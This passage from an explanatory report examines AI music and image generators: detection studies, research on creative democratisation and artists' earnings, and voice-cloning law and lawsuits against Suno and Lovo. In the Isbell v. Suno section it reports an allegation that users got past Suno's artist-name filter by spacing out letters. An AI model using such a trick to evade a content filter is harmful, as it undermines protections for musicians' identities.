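That figure is less informative than it sounds. It appears to count everyone who misjudged at least one of the three songs. Someone who flipped a coin for each song would get all three right 12.5% of the time, so a success rate of 3% is well below chance. One possible explanation is that listeners tend to assume music is human. If they called every song human 80% of the time, regardless of what they heard, the share with three correct answers would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2%. The result is therefore what one would expect from people who can't hear any difference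 and usually assume a song is human. A different three songs might also have given a different number.

Flavio Figueiredo and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment in *Echoes of Humanity* (2025). Listeners heard pairs of songs, one human and one AI-generated, and had to pick the AI one, so a tendency to assume that music is human couldn't lower their scores. The AI songs came from ordinary Suno users, which avoided the risk of the researchers choosing unusually good or bad examples.

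Each listener judged some random pairs and some pairs of similar songs. Listeners did little better than chance on the random pairs but were right about two-thirds of the time on the similar ones. This is probably because an odd voice or a blurred cymbal is easier to notice when comparing two folk ballads than when comparing a folk ballad with a dance track, which differ in many other ways. Listeners' comments did focus on the singing and on technical flaws in the sound. Suno has since retired the models that generated the songs, so listeners may find songs from v6 harder to recognise.

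## Evidence on whether these tools open art to more people

Suno's user numbers don't show how many users had never made music before, or whether their songs were any good. Most research on these questions uses pictures and short stories, so the findings may not apply to songs.

### Who makes more

The best-documented increase is among people who already made pictures. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, studied more than 50,000 users of a large art-sharing site, about 5,800 of whom took up image generators. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

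effect = adopters' change over time − other users' change over time

If adopters go from 10 pictures a month to 16 while other users go from 10 to 11, the estimated effect is 6 − 1 = 5 pictures a month. Subtracting the other users' change removes the effect of anything that changed activity across the whole site, such as a busy season.

Zhou and Lee found that adopters posted about 7 extra pictures in the month they started and 15 extra in the next. The gain later shrank, and they estimated an overall increase of 25%. They ran several checks and concluded that the rise wasn't explained by people taking up the tool when they were already keen to make more art.

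*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, around the launch of the anime image generator NovelAI in October 2022. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but fewer than 0.5% of established creators had adopted AI, so newcomers probably made most of the AI-generated pictures.

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, found something similar on a large stock-image site that began accepting AI images in December 2022. The number of active sellers rose by 88%, or about 940 a month, even though the number selling only non-AI images fell by 23%.

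None of these studies surveyed the newcomers about whether they had lacked the money, training or physical ability to make art before. Some may have been artists from other sites, or businesses that wanted cheap stock images. For music, *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025) claims to be the first systematic analysis of Suno and Udio users, but it covers only songs that users published, so it would miss a birthday song sent privately to a relative.

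### What beginners gain and what skill still adds

The clearest evidence that AI helps weaker creators comes from a study of story writing. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, while others could ask the language model GPT-4 for one story idea or for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help. Access to five ideas raised ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness (roughly, how publishable the story was) by 9.0%.

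The writers had first taken a creativity test that asked for ten words as different from one another as possible. Those with low scores gained the most. When they had five GPT-4 ideas available, raters judged their stories up to 26.6% better written and 22.6% more enjoyable, about level with the stories of high scorers, who gained little. GPT-4 supplied only ideas, and the writers still wrote the stories themselves. Suno leaves far less for the user to do, so its effect on beginners could be quite different.

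Studies of songwriting tools are less conclusive. In *CoLyricist* (2026), two music experts judged lyrics by novices and experienced writers to be broadly comparable, but everyone had used the same AI tool. The study had no unaided lyrics for comparison, so it is unclear whether the tool closed a gap between the groups or the task was too short to reveal one. *Amuse* (2024) included a comparison without AI help. People took about 17 and a half minutes to write a song with or without it, and rated the results about equally.

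*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 professional artists and 49 other people with similar levels of education. Everyone wrote prompts of up to 30 words for the same image generator. One task was to copy a picture as closely as possible, and the other was to depart from it as far as possible.

The artists, who had worked in art for an average of 22 years, did only slightly better than the other group at both copying a picture and departing from it. On CLIP's similarity scale, where 1 is a perfect match, the artists' copies scored about 0.90 and the other group's about 0.03 less. When the task was to depart from the original, the artists' pictures were 0.02 further from it than the other group's. GPT-4o, writing its own prompts, matched the artists at copying and, on average, departed further from the original than either group.

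The small gap supports the claim of democratisation better than the paper's title suggests. But Somepalli and colleagues found that CLIP responds more to content than to style, so it may miss much of what artists do well. A picture can also be very different from the original without being good.

Making more pictures can spread success more widely even if the tool doesn't improve anyone's ideas. In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) followed 31,076 artists for 27 months. They represented each picture's subject as a point in space and counted a picture as novel if it lay on the smallest boundary enclosing all the points.

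AI users produced more novel pictures than similar artists who didn't use AI, but only because they produced more pictures overall. The share of their pictures that were novel fell. The top tenth of AI users made about 35% of the group's novel pictures before the tools arrived and 23% by late 2023, while the share made by the top tenth of the other artists stayed above 30%. Novel pictures began to be spread more evenly among AI users after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which anyone could download and fine-tune. That may have helped less prominent artists, though other tools improved over the same months.

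### Whether the results become more alike

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, AI ideas improved individual stories but made them more alike. Access to one AI idea raised a story's average similarity to the others by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, which is about 11% of the 8.1-point range of scores among stories written without AI.

Zhou and Lee found a more mixed pattern in pictures. AI users' subjects became less novel on average, but the most novel subjects became even more novel. Average and peak novelty both fell in the pictures' visual features, which are closer to what this report calls style.

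Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, worked out how diversity changes as more people use the same AI:

diversity = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × D

Here x is the share of people using AI. H is the average difference between two works made without AI, A is the average difference between two made with it, and D is the average difference between a work made with AI and one made without it.

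Suppose H and D are both 0.6 and A is 0.3. If half the population uses AI, diversity is 0.15 + 0.075 + 0.3 = 0.525, slightly below the original 0.6. If everyone does, it drops to 0.3. The loss is easy to miss early on. If D is larger than H, diversity rises at first, because the AI works add something unlike the human ones.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on short stories and imaginative scientific hypotheses. Diversity fell most when they assumed that people copied the AI's answer, and less when people edited the AI's draft or gave the AI their own draft to finish. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports similar results from two randomised trials. People who kept working with the AI moved away from its first suggestions and recovered much, but not all, of the lost diversity.

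The stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied seems to contradict this, because variety there rose by 28% to 35%. But the AI images were added to a large collection of human-made images instead of replacing it, and they came from many new sellers with different requests. The gain may not last if human sellers keep leaving.

Someone making a birthday song loses little if thousands of other songs resemble it, because the family will hear only one and won't notice. The similarity hurts people who listen to many songs and musicians who are trying to sound different.

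### Orders, attention and pay

The most encouraging evidence for working artists also comes from the NovelAI launch. Hackers leaked the model three days later, and people in China, who had had little access to such tools, could run it for free. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) compares orders for anime characters on a leading Chinese site for commissioned art with orders for wallpaper, which the model affected less.

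They report that the average price of an anime picture fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%. These can't all be ordinary percentages, because a 64% fall in price and a 121% rise in orders would cut revenue by about 20% (0.36 × 2.21 ≈ 0.80). The figures are consistent as changes in logarithms, since −0.64 + 1.21 = 0.57, close to the reported 0.56. If they are log changes, prices fell by about 47%, orders rose by about 235% and revenue rose by about 75%.

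Artists who had joined before the leak won 97% of the orders placed after it, so newcomers using AI did not displace them. Most of the growth came from cheap personal orders, the kind someone might place for a gift. But artists had to complete more than three times as many orders for less than twice the money. The data end in February 2023, less than five months after the leak.

Kim and colleagues compared human illustrators on Pixiv with comic artists before and after the same launch. AI threatened comic artists less because it struggled to keep a character consistent from panel to panel. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to the comic artists', and by 14.3% among those who linked to sites where they sold work. Illustrators' pictures also received fewer bookmarks. These findings are compatible with the result from the commission site, because a customer there pays for one particular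 picture, while illustrators on Pixiv compete for the attention of people browsing.

Stock-image sellers face more direct competition. Total sales on the site Goldberg and Lam studied rose 39%, but sales of non-AI images fell substantially. The site sets one price for all images, so human sellers can't charge less to compete with AI images or charge more for handmade ones.

National figures show less damage. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) found little evidence that US artists in occupations more exposed to language models lost earnings through 2023, and mixed evidence on employment. Exposure to language models may not capture the threat from image or song generators.

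In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers from top US creative writing programmes and several AI models imitated acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers compared the passages without knowing which were AI-generated. When the models were given only instructions and sample passages, readers with writing training strongly preferred the human versions.

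The researchers then fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Trained readers now picked the AI passage as closer to the author's style about 74% of the time, and general readers about 80%. For writing quality, trained readers preferred the AI passage 58% of the time and general readers 70%. On style, trained readers picked the AI passage nearly three times as often as the human one. The paper reports an odds ratio of 8.16 for these judgements, which is larger because it divides the odds of picking the AI passage (0.74/0.26) by the odds of picking the human one (0.26/0.74).

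The median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words was $81 per author, while the human writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. But the $81 covers only raw text that still needs a lot of editing, and convincing short passages don't show that the model can produce a convincing novel. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers gave the human writers 20 sample passages and a description of the style, but trained the model on everything the author had published.

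### The CISAC forecast

The best-known forecast for musicians, CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (December 2024), put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. CISAC, an international confederation of the societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators, paid the consultancy PMP Strategy for the study. It says it did so to show "the enormous value that copyright works bring" to AI companies. CISAC was therefore not a neutral sponsor, though that doesn't make the forecast wrong.

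PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) estimated the loss at €4 billion in 2028 and €10 billion over five years. If €4 billion is 24% of what music creators would otherwise earn, that income would be about €17 billion in 2028. The loss is relative to a world without generative AI, so musicians' total income could grow even if the forecast is right. The study also assumed that regulation would not change, according to Fair Trade Music International's 2024 announcement of the same title.

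Later events allow only a partial check of PMP Strategy's forecast. It counted unpaid use of creators' work as one source of loss. Suno's deals with labels have begun to change that, though not yet for the artists themselves. The forecast also put AI music services' revenue at €4 billion in 2028. Suno's two million subscribers, paying $8 to $30 a month, would bring in $192 million to $720 million a year, so the industry would have to grow quickly to reach €4 billion.

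AI-generated music gets only a small share of Deezer's streams, which suggests that listeners have not yet switched to it in large numbers. But Deezer's figures wouldn't include an advertiser who uses AI music instead of hiring a composer.

### What illustrators see in a copy

In *Copying style, Extracting value*, Porquet, Wang and Chilton (2024) asked four professional illustrators in New York to judge imitations of their own work. With permission, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 30 pictures by each artist and let each artist use the resulting model for two to three hours. Three of the seven illustrators they approached refused, and two of those three felt that watching a machine easily reproduce their life's work would be too confronting.

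The four artists recognised their colours, textures and shading, but none thought the model had captured their style. One said the texture in a landscape could have been grass or rocks, which she would have drawn differently. Another complained that the act of drawing was missing. The artists also saw their choice of subjects as part of their style.

The illustrators were more impressed by the copies of one another's work than by the copies of their own. One said that her model's pictures lacked the best part of her drawing, the varying thickness of her lines. Another illustrator, who didn't know her work well, thought the model had reproduced her brushwork. Clients may judge more like the second illustrator, so an artist could still lose a job to a copy that the artist considers a failure.

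None of the four illustrators said they feared replacement, but one described a client who wanted 30 images in two weeks, plus animation, and was "prompting me like an AI". The study is small and uses a model from 2022, and people who found the idea most upsetting were less likely to take part. It is better evidence of what illustrators value in their work than of how many are losing income.

### When people learn that a machine made it

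The readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment didn't know which passages came from AI. In 2023, Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues tested how people judge pictures when they are told who made them. They showed people AI-generated pictures, randomly labeled as made by a human or by an AI. People liked the pictures with human labels more and rated them higher for beauty, depth and worth. Since AI had made all the pictures, the labels must have caused the difference.

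The same year, C. Blaine Horton and colleagues reported six experiments in which 2,965 people valued art less when it was labeled as AI art, even if they said they couldn't tell it from human art. Daniel Shank and colleagues found that listeners liked classical pieces less when they believed an AI had composed them. This belief made no difference for electronic music, perhaps because listeners already expected it to sound artificial.

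Labels could therefore protect some of the demand for human work. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) explains that people who commission art online pay partly for assurance that the artist is as skilled as claimed, and that sketches and unfinished versions can help prove this. But even with labels, a customer who slightly prefers human art may not pay a hundred times the price of an AI picture.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), many writers who learned that they had preferred AI writing began to value writing for its process and intention rather than the quality of the text. Similarly, a relative might prefer a clumsy birthday song that the giver wrote and sang over a polished one made by machine.

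### The argument over "democratisation"

Defenders of these tools say that many people with talent and ideas lack lessons, studio time, or the use of their hands or voice. The country singer Randy Travis lost most of his ability to sing after a stroke in 2013. In 2024 he released "Where That Came From", for which another singer, James Dupré, recorded a guide vocal that software converted into Travis's voice. The song shows what voice conversion can do for a disabled musician, but Travis had a catalogue of recordings and a professional team, so it is little evidence of what the technology can do for a disabled beginner.

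The argument about money has broader support, because free plans and free models have removed much of the cost of producing a finished picture or song. In *What's in a text-to-image prompt?*, Dehouche and Dehouche (2023) argue that image generators could also make art teaching cheaper by letting students experiment with styles and techniques. They based this conclusion on an analysis of 72,980 prompts and did not test whether students learned more.

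Defenders also compare these tools to the camera and the sampler. The camera gave people who couldn't afford a painted portrait a likeness of their family, and photography became an art with its own skills. The sampler let musicians build songs from recordings they couldn't have played themselves. The sampler is the closer comparison, since a camera doesn't need other artists' work to function. But unlike a musician with a sampler, who chooses which recording to take from, a Suno user doesn't know whose music shaped the song.

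Critics reply that having access to a style is different from having the skill to create one. The experiments partly support them. AI ideas improved weak writers' stories, but Doshi and Hauser didn't test whether those writers could write a better story alone afterwards. The objection doesn't apply to many users, such as someone who wants one birthday song and isn't trying to become a songwriter.

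The critics' economic argument is harder to dismiss. *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (Ghosh and Fossas, 2022) argues that image generators move profits from artists to the owners of models, but that they could help artists if companies deployed them responsibly. The Chinese commission site is a counterexample, at least for its first few months, because established artists there won nearly all the new orders. Goldberg and Lam's results fit the critics' account better, but they don't think their findings justify a ban, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, because buyers gained from the greater choice.

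Users have much more control over a model they can download. Someone with a copy of Stable Diffusion or ACE-Step can keep using and modifying it, whereas Suno's customers had no say when the company retired its older models and limited downloads. Downloadable models don't give similar control to the artists whose work trained them.

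## Consent to the use of a voice or identity

Cloning a singer's voice without permission can deprive the singer of money, because a company that wants a star's voice in an advertisement would normally have to pay for it. It can also take away the singer's control over what they appear to endorse. In 1988, the snack company Frito-Lay advertised corn chips with an imitation of Tom Waits's voice. Waits had a policy of not doing commercials, so he lost that control but no fee that he would have accepted.

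Deception is another possible wrong. A label such as "AI-generated" prevents most of it, but doesn't give the singer back control over how her voice is used. If a labelled clone of a vegetarian singer's voice advertised hamburgers, nobody would think she had recorded the advertisement, but it would still use her fame to sell something she objects to.

The sound of a voice alone probably can't belong to anyone, because two people can have similar voices by chance. Oetken (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, a federal court ruling on voice cloning, gives the example of a new voice actor who happens to sound like an established one. The newcomer does nothing wrong by taking work. The objection to cloning is therefore mainly that it uses the sound to trade on a particular person's identity.

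Using a dead singer's voice without consent can deprive the heirs of income, but it is harder to say how it harms the singer, who can't lose money or feel humiliated. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that some interests, such as an interest in one's reputation, survive death. Followers of Epicurus would reply that nobody is left to harm. Even if Feinberg is right, the case for protection probably weakens as the people who knew the singer die, which supports a time limit rather than a permanent right.

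Parody is the clearest case for allowing imitation without consent. The audience has to recognise the target, and many targets would refuse permission, so requiring consent would let famous people veto jokes about themselves.

Singers may also agree to one use of their voice and refuse another. One might let a company train a model on her recordings as long as users can't request her voice. Another might let strangers clone his voice but object to its use in a song with racist lyrics. Much of the legal trouble comes from treating one of these permissions as if it included the others.

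### Imitations in advertising

US law on imitated voices comes mostly from the states. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the case about the "Do You Wanna Dance" commercial, a federal appeals court applied California's common law, which judges develop through their decisions. It held that a seller is liable if

- the voice is distinctive,
- it belongs to a professional singer and is widely known, and
- the seller deliberately imitates it to sell a product.

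Bette Midler had to rely on common law because California's statute covered only the use of a person's actual voice, and the voice in the commercial was Ula Hedwig's.

Waits won under the same rule. Frito-Lay's advertising agency had hired Stephen Carter, a singer who had performed Waits's songs for years, to record a radio commercial for Doritos. Frito-Lay argued on appeal that the trial judge had let the jury confuse Waits's voice with his style, which nobody owns. The appeals court disagreed in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) and upheld an award of $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. The compensation included $100,000 for the value of Waits's services and $200,000 for injury to his feelings.

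These rulings protect famous singers from advertisers, but they do little for an unknown singer and don't apply to someone who imitates a star for fun.

### The synthetic Jay-Z recordings

In April 2020, the rapper Jay-Z's company, Roc Nation, asked YouTube to take down two recordings of a synthetic version of his voice. In one, the voice recited "To be, or not to be" from *Hamlet*, and in the other it rapped Billy Joel's "We Didn't Start the Fire". An anonymous hobbyist had made both and labelled them as synthetic. YouTube removed the recordings but soon restored them, saying that the requests were incomplete.

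Roc Nation mainly objected that the clips impersonated Jay-Z, and copyright law was poorly suited to that complaint. *Hamlet* is out of copyright, and Jay-Z had no rights in Joel's song. The copyright in his recordings didn't cover the clips, because their sounds were new. The model had presumably been trained on those recordings, but training wasn't the main objection. *Midler* wouldn't have helped much either, since the hobbyist wasn't using the voice to sell a product.

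### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee passed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, in March 2024. It expanded a 1984 law that had grown out of disputes over Elvis Presley's image. Together, the old and new provisions work as follows:

- A voice is any sound that listeners can readily identify as a particular person's, whether it is the real voice or a simulation.
- Everyone, famous or not, has a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness, and can sell or license it.
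- The right passes to the person's heirs. It lasts for ten years after death, and then until two years go by without commercial use.
- Anyone who knowingly uses a person's voice in advertising without consent is liable.
- So is anyone who publishes, performs or otherwise makes a voice available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise it. The use doesn't have to be an advertisement.
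- A company or individual who distributes software or a service is liable if its "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation.
- A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf.
- News, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody are exempt to the extent that the US Constitution's First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, protects them.

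The clause on tools is the most unusual. A downloadable voice model that can only produce Taylor Swift's voice is an easy case. General voice conversion software is harder, since people can also use it on their own voices or with permission. Suno is harder still, because most of its songs probably aren't meant to sound like any particular singer. The clause on making a voice available to the public may therefore be a better basis for suing a song service.

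The Act also applies to imitations made without AI. Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola under it in November 2025, alleging that an advertising agency had hired a tribute singer to sound as much like Cash as possible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash’s Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025). Cash died in 2003, so the estate's claim also depends on the clause that extends the right for as long as the heirs keep using it.

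### What the Lovo case decided

The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, a company that sells synthetic narration. Lovo asked J. Paul Oetken, a federal judge in New York, to dismiss the case before trial, so he had to assume that the actors' allegations were true.

Both actors had sold recordings through the freelance website Fiverr, Lehrman for $1,200 and Sage for $400. The anonymous buyers worked for Lovo. One told Lehrman that his recordings were for "research purposes only", and the other told Sage that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements and would stay inside the company. In 2023 the actors heard a podcast narrated in a voice that sounded like Lehrman's. Lovo had been selling clones of both voices, Lehrman's under the name Kyle Snow and Sage's under the name Sally Coleman.

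The actors had agreed to make recordings for a limited purpose, but not to the sale of their voices. Oetken ruled that the messages on Fiverr could count as a contract, even though the buyers had not used their real names. Anyone who sells a recording may therefore be able to create an enforceable limit on its use by asking what the buyer will do with it.

The judge rejected the claim that the clones infringed copyright, for much the same reason that copyright didn't fit the Jay-Z recordings. The claim over Lovo's use of part of Sage's actual recording in an investor presentation could go ahead.

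The trademark claims failed too. A trademark identifies who made a product, whereas Lehrman and Sage's clients pay for the voice itself. Judge Oetken cited an earlier case in which Babe Ruth's daughters could not use trademark law to keep his photographs out of a baseball calendar, because the photographs were part of the calendar's content and did not indicate who had made it.

New York's Civil Rights Law suited the actors' complaint much better. They had to show that Lovo had

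1. used their voices,
2. in New York,
3. for advertising or trade,
4. without their written consent.

Judge Oetken rejected Lovo's argument that New York's law didn't cover digital copies of living people because the state had added a separate section on digital replicas of the dead. New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image could count as a person's portrait, and he saw no reason to treat voices differently. Using false names for the voices didn't help Lovo either, because the law protects a person's voice as well as their name.

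Such claims must be brought within one year of first publication, and Lovo had published some of the material well over a year before the suit. But Oetken accepted that each new recording made with a cloned voice might restart the time limit. He thought cloning might be worse than older kinds of misuse because a short sample can produce a voice "capable of saying anything, forever."

Unlike *Midler*, the ruling helps people who aren't famous. It doesn't establish that Lovo did what the actors allege, and other states don't have to follow New York's law.

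### Proposals for a broader right

In July 2024 the US Copyright Office published a report on digital replicas, meaning realistic but false depictions of a person, and recommended a new federal law. It wanted the law to

- protect everyone, not just celebrities, for at least their lifetime;
- apply when someone distributes a replica, but not when they only make one;
- apply without a commercial purpose, but only to people who know that the replica is of a real person and unauthorised;
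- let people license their voices for limited periods but not sell the right outright.

The Office recommended against protecting an artist's style in the same law. A user could therefore ask for country pop with a bright female voice, but could not publish a song in a convincing copy of Swift's voice.

In April 2025, US senators from both parties reintroduced the NO FAKES Act, which has similar aims. It would let someone who finds an unauthorised replica ask a platform to remove it, as Jay-Z's company tried to do through copyright. It would also make companies liable for products designed primarily to produce unauthorised replicas of specific people. In November 2026, musicians suing Suno still had to rely on the laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico, as Houghton reports, rather than a federal right to their voices.

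In June 2025, Denmark's government proposed changing the country's copyright law instead. Everyone could object when others share realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice, and this right would last until 50 years after death. Performers would get similar protection against imitations of their performances. The proposal exempts parody and satire and would take effect on 31 March 2026.

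| | Who can claim | What the other person must do | After death |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Midler* rule, California | Widely known professional singers | Imitate the voice deliberately to sell a product | A separate statute applies |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Any living person | Use the voice in advertising or trade without written consent | A separate section covers digital replicas |
| ELVIS Act, Tennessee | Anyone | Use the voice in advertising, or knowingly make it public, without authorisation | Ten years, then while in commercial use |
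| NO FAKES Act, 2025 bill | Anyone | Knowingly make a highly realistic replica public without authorisation | Ten years, renewable up to 70 |

Playing a birthday song in Swift's cloned voice to a few relatives at home would probably break none of these rules. Posting the song on TikTok could break Tennessee's, and using it to advertise a bakery could break several of them.

### Parody, news and free speech

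Many people object to these laws on free-speech grounds. A broad right over voices could let a politician suppress satire or an estate block an unflattering documentary. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has warned that the NO FAKES Act would lead platforms to remove lawful speech, because deleting a disputed clip is safer for them than defending it.

The exemptions are a partial answer. New York's law doesn't cover newsworthy uses, as Oetken notes, and Tennessee's expressly exempts satire and parody. But they help most when a case reaches a judge. A platform that receives thousands of complaints has little reason to check whether each clip qualifies as parody, and the person who made the clip may not be able to afford a lawyer.

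Supporters of publicity rights reply that free speech doesn't include taking a performer's whole act. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't protect a television station that had broadcast a human cannonball's entire performance without his consent. In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), California's highest court asked whether an artist had turned a celebrity's likeness into something new or merely reproduced it. It ruled against the artist, who had sold T-shirts with his realistic drawing of the Three Stooges.

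A synthetic Jay-Z reciting *Hamlet* could be protected under this test, because much of the interest comes from the odd combination. A new love song in his cloned voice would be harder to defend, because it might replace a song he could have recorded.

### Isbell and others v. Suno

The country and rock singer Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued Suno in federal court in Boston on 31 August 2026, on behalf of musicians in general. The plaintiffs object to what they say Suno has done with their names, voices and other signs of their identity. The suit does not claim copyright infringement or ownership of any style.

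*Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that Suno built its service to use a musician's name as a "retrieval key". According to the complaint, when someone typed only a name, Suno returned a song, a written description and a picture that all evoked the musician. In the complaint's examples, "Camper Van Beethoven", the name of plaintiff David Lowery's band, produced quirky late-1980s rock with touches of accordion and fiddle, and "Ed Calle", the name of a Florida saxophonist, produced Latin jazz and a picture of a saxophone under palm trees.

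The plaintiffs argue that the prompt contained only the musician's name, so anything in the song that identifies the musician must come from how Suno chose to build the system. Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action* reports their claims that users could get round the name filter by putting spaces between the letters, and that marketers paid by Suno had taught people to do this. They also allege that when the filter did remove a name, Suno sometimes suggested "similar styles", which they treat as evidence that Suno had recognised the musician (Complete Music Update, 2026).

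The suit also concerns "voiceprints", measurements that can identify a person by voice. The plaintiffs allege that Suno computed and stored details of singers' pitch, resonance and breathing without the written consent that Illinois's biometric privacy law requires. Other musicians have made similar claims against Suno, Udio's owner and Google, as ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law* reports.

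Suno disputes the allegations. A spokesperson told Houghton (2026), in *Suno steals Artist Identities, Jason Isbell wants to stop it*, that the service exists to help people create original music, "not to trade on anyone's name." On 3 November the company asked the court to dismiss the case. Klein reports that its lawyers likened typing a name to a producer in a studio asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". They argued that

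- the First Amendment protects using a name as shorthand for a sound;
- the service turns names into general descriptions before generating the music;
- federal copyright law overrides the state claims, because Congress chose not to protect style.

The comparison with a producer is persuasive when applied to the typed name, because people need names to talk about music and a law against saying "like Jason Isbell" would be absurd. It is less persuasive if the resulting song contains a recognisable copy of his voice. It is also not clear that copyright overrides a claim about a voice. Oetken rejected that argument in the Lovo case because New York's law protects a person's identity, but his ruling doesn't bind the court in Boston.

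The published examples are stronger evidence that Suno responded to musicians' names than that it copied their voices. The plaintiffs say the song for "jason isbell" had his "characteristic clear male vocals and country twang", which would describe many other singers. Their example for the blues guitarist Buddy Guy is more specific, because they claim the vocals resembled his in timbre, register and phrasing. A blind test could help settle the matter by having listeners hear songs made from a musician's name and songs made from a general description, then say whom each singer sounded like.

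Outsiders also can't tell from the songs alone whether Suno stored voiceprints. A music model may learn enough about a voice to imitate it without storing a separate set of measurements under the singer's name.

On 24 November, 16 more musicians and estates joined the suit. Suno had argued that the original four couldn't sue under the laws of states where they didn't live or on behalf of the dead, so the group added plaintiffs from ten more states and the heirs of two singers. The judge denied Suno's motion the next day. Houghton presents the denial as keeping the case alive, but the judge issued it in light of the new complaint, so it doesn't appear to be a ruling on whether the claims are sound.

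### Elvis Presley Enterprises v. Suno

The owners of Presley's name, image and music sued Suno in a California federal court on 6 November 2026. Like the Isbell plaintiffs, they allege that Suno exploited a musician's identity, but they also claim copyright infringement.

So (2026) reports in *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act* that the plaintiffs submitted almost 50 recordings, which they say contain a voice "readily identifiable" as Presley's. That wording closely follows the definition of a voice in the ELVIS Act. Their claim is also easier to test than Isbell's, since people know Presley's voice well and could listen to the recordings. They want damages, a full record of the training data, and an order for Suno to destroy its unauthorised copies.

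Presley died in 1977, so he can't be asked to consent to the use of his voice or identity. Under Tennessee's law, his heirs or the companies that bought his rights decide instead. This protects the value of his name, but the owners' commercial interests may differ from his wishes, and they could license an advertisement he would have hated.

Suno did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the suit, according to The Express Tribune's *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem's publisher sue AI music generator Suno* (2026). In earlier cases it has argued that training on copyrighted music is fair use. Fair use is a defence to a copyright claim, so even if a court accepts it, it would not by itself defeat a claim about Presley's voice.

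### Singers who offer their voices

Some musicians have invited people to clone their voices. In 2021 Holly Herndon, who had compared Jukebox to music piracy, released Holly+, a website that turned an uploaded recording into one in her voice. Anyone could experiment with it, while a member-run group decided which works to approve officially. When the group sold an approved work, half the income went to its creator, 40% to the group and 10% to Herndon.

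In April 2023, days after streaming services removed "Heart on My Sleeve", the singer Grimes offered to let anyone release a song in her cloned voice in return for half the royalties from the recording. She said she would offer any collaborator the same deal. She later released software for making the clones. Her consent had limits, as she reserved the right to take down songs with especially toxic lyrics.

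Both women could make these offers because they controlled the rights. Grimes said she had no record label at the time. Both also had an audience, and an unknown singer making the same offer might find few people to accept it.

### Who consents when a label signs

Labels now negotiate similar permissions for thousands of artists at once. In November 2025, Warner settled its lawsuit against Suno and announced a partnership with the company (Varona, 2025, *Warner Music, Suno Settle AI Suit, Unveil Partnership*). Warner said that artists and songwriters would have "full control" over whether new AI songs could use their names, likenesses and voices. Universal settled with Udio, which plans to let users make songs with the voices of artists who opt in, and to credit and pay those artists.

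These promises mainly cover imitation, so an artist may be able to refuse a Suno product built around their voice while their label still supplies their recordings for training.

A label can usually license a recording it owns without asking everyone who played on it. Isbell and his fellow plaintiffs argue that such a licence doesn't cover the performer's identity, which belongs to the performer unless the performer has licensed it separately. If they are right, Suno's deals with labels don't settle whether it may imitate a singer, which depends on each artist's contract.

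Session musicians have the least say in how their playing is used. The saxophonist Calle has played on more than 1,700 albums, including records by Frank Sinatra and Gloria Estefan, so several labels could license his playing without consulting him. Publicity law may not help him much, because it protects his name more clearly than the tone of his saxophone.

The American Federation of Musicians, a union that represents many such players, sued Warner and Universal in 2026. It alleges that the companies licensed its members' work for AI training without consent and kept the settlement money, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). The outcome may depend on what the musicians' contracts say about new uses of old recordings. Many of those contracts long predate AI training, so even if they permit it, the musicians hardly made an informed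 choice.

Giving singers a right over their voices doesn't protect them if a label can demand that right as a condition of a contract. Oetken describes how the explorer Jacques Cousteau assigned his intellectual property to a society, which later stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business. Tennessee also lets people transfer the right to their voice. The Copyright Office wanted to ban such transfers and suggested capping licences at five to ten years, so that a singer who signed a bad deal at 20 would regain control of their voice by 30.

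## Copyright in the works used for training

Songwriters whose melodies were used to train Suno and illustrators whose pictures were used to train Stable Diffusion usually rely on copyright, since a right over one's own voice doesn't help them. Copyright restricts the copying of particular works but leaves people free to imitate a style.

### Why anyone can imitate a style

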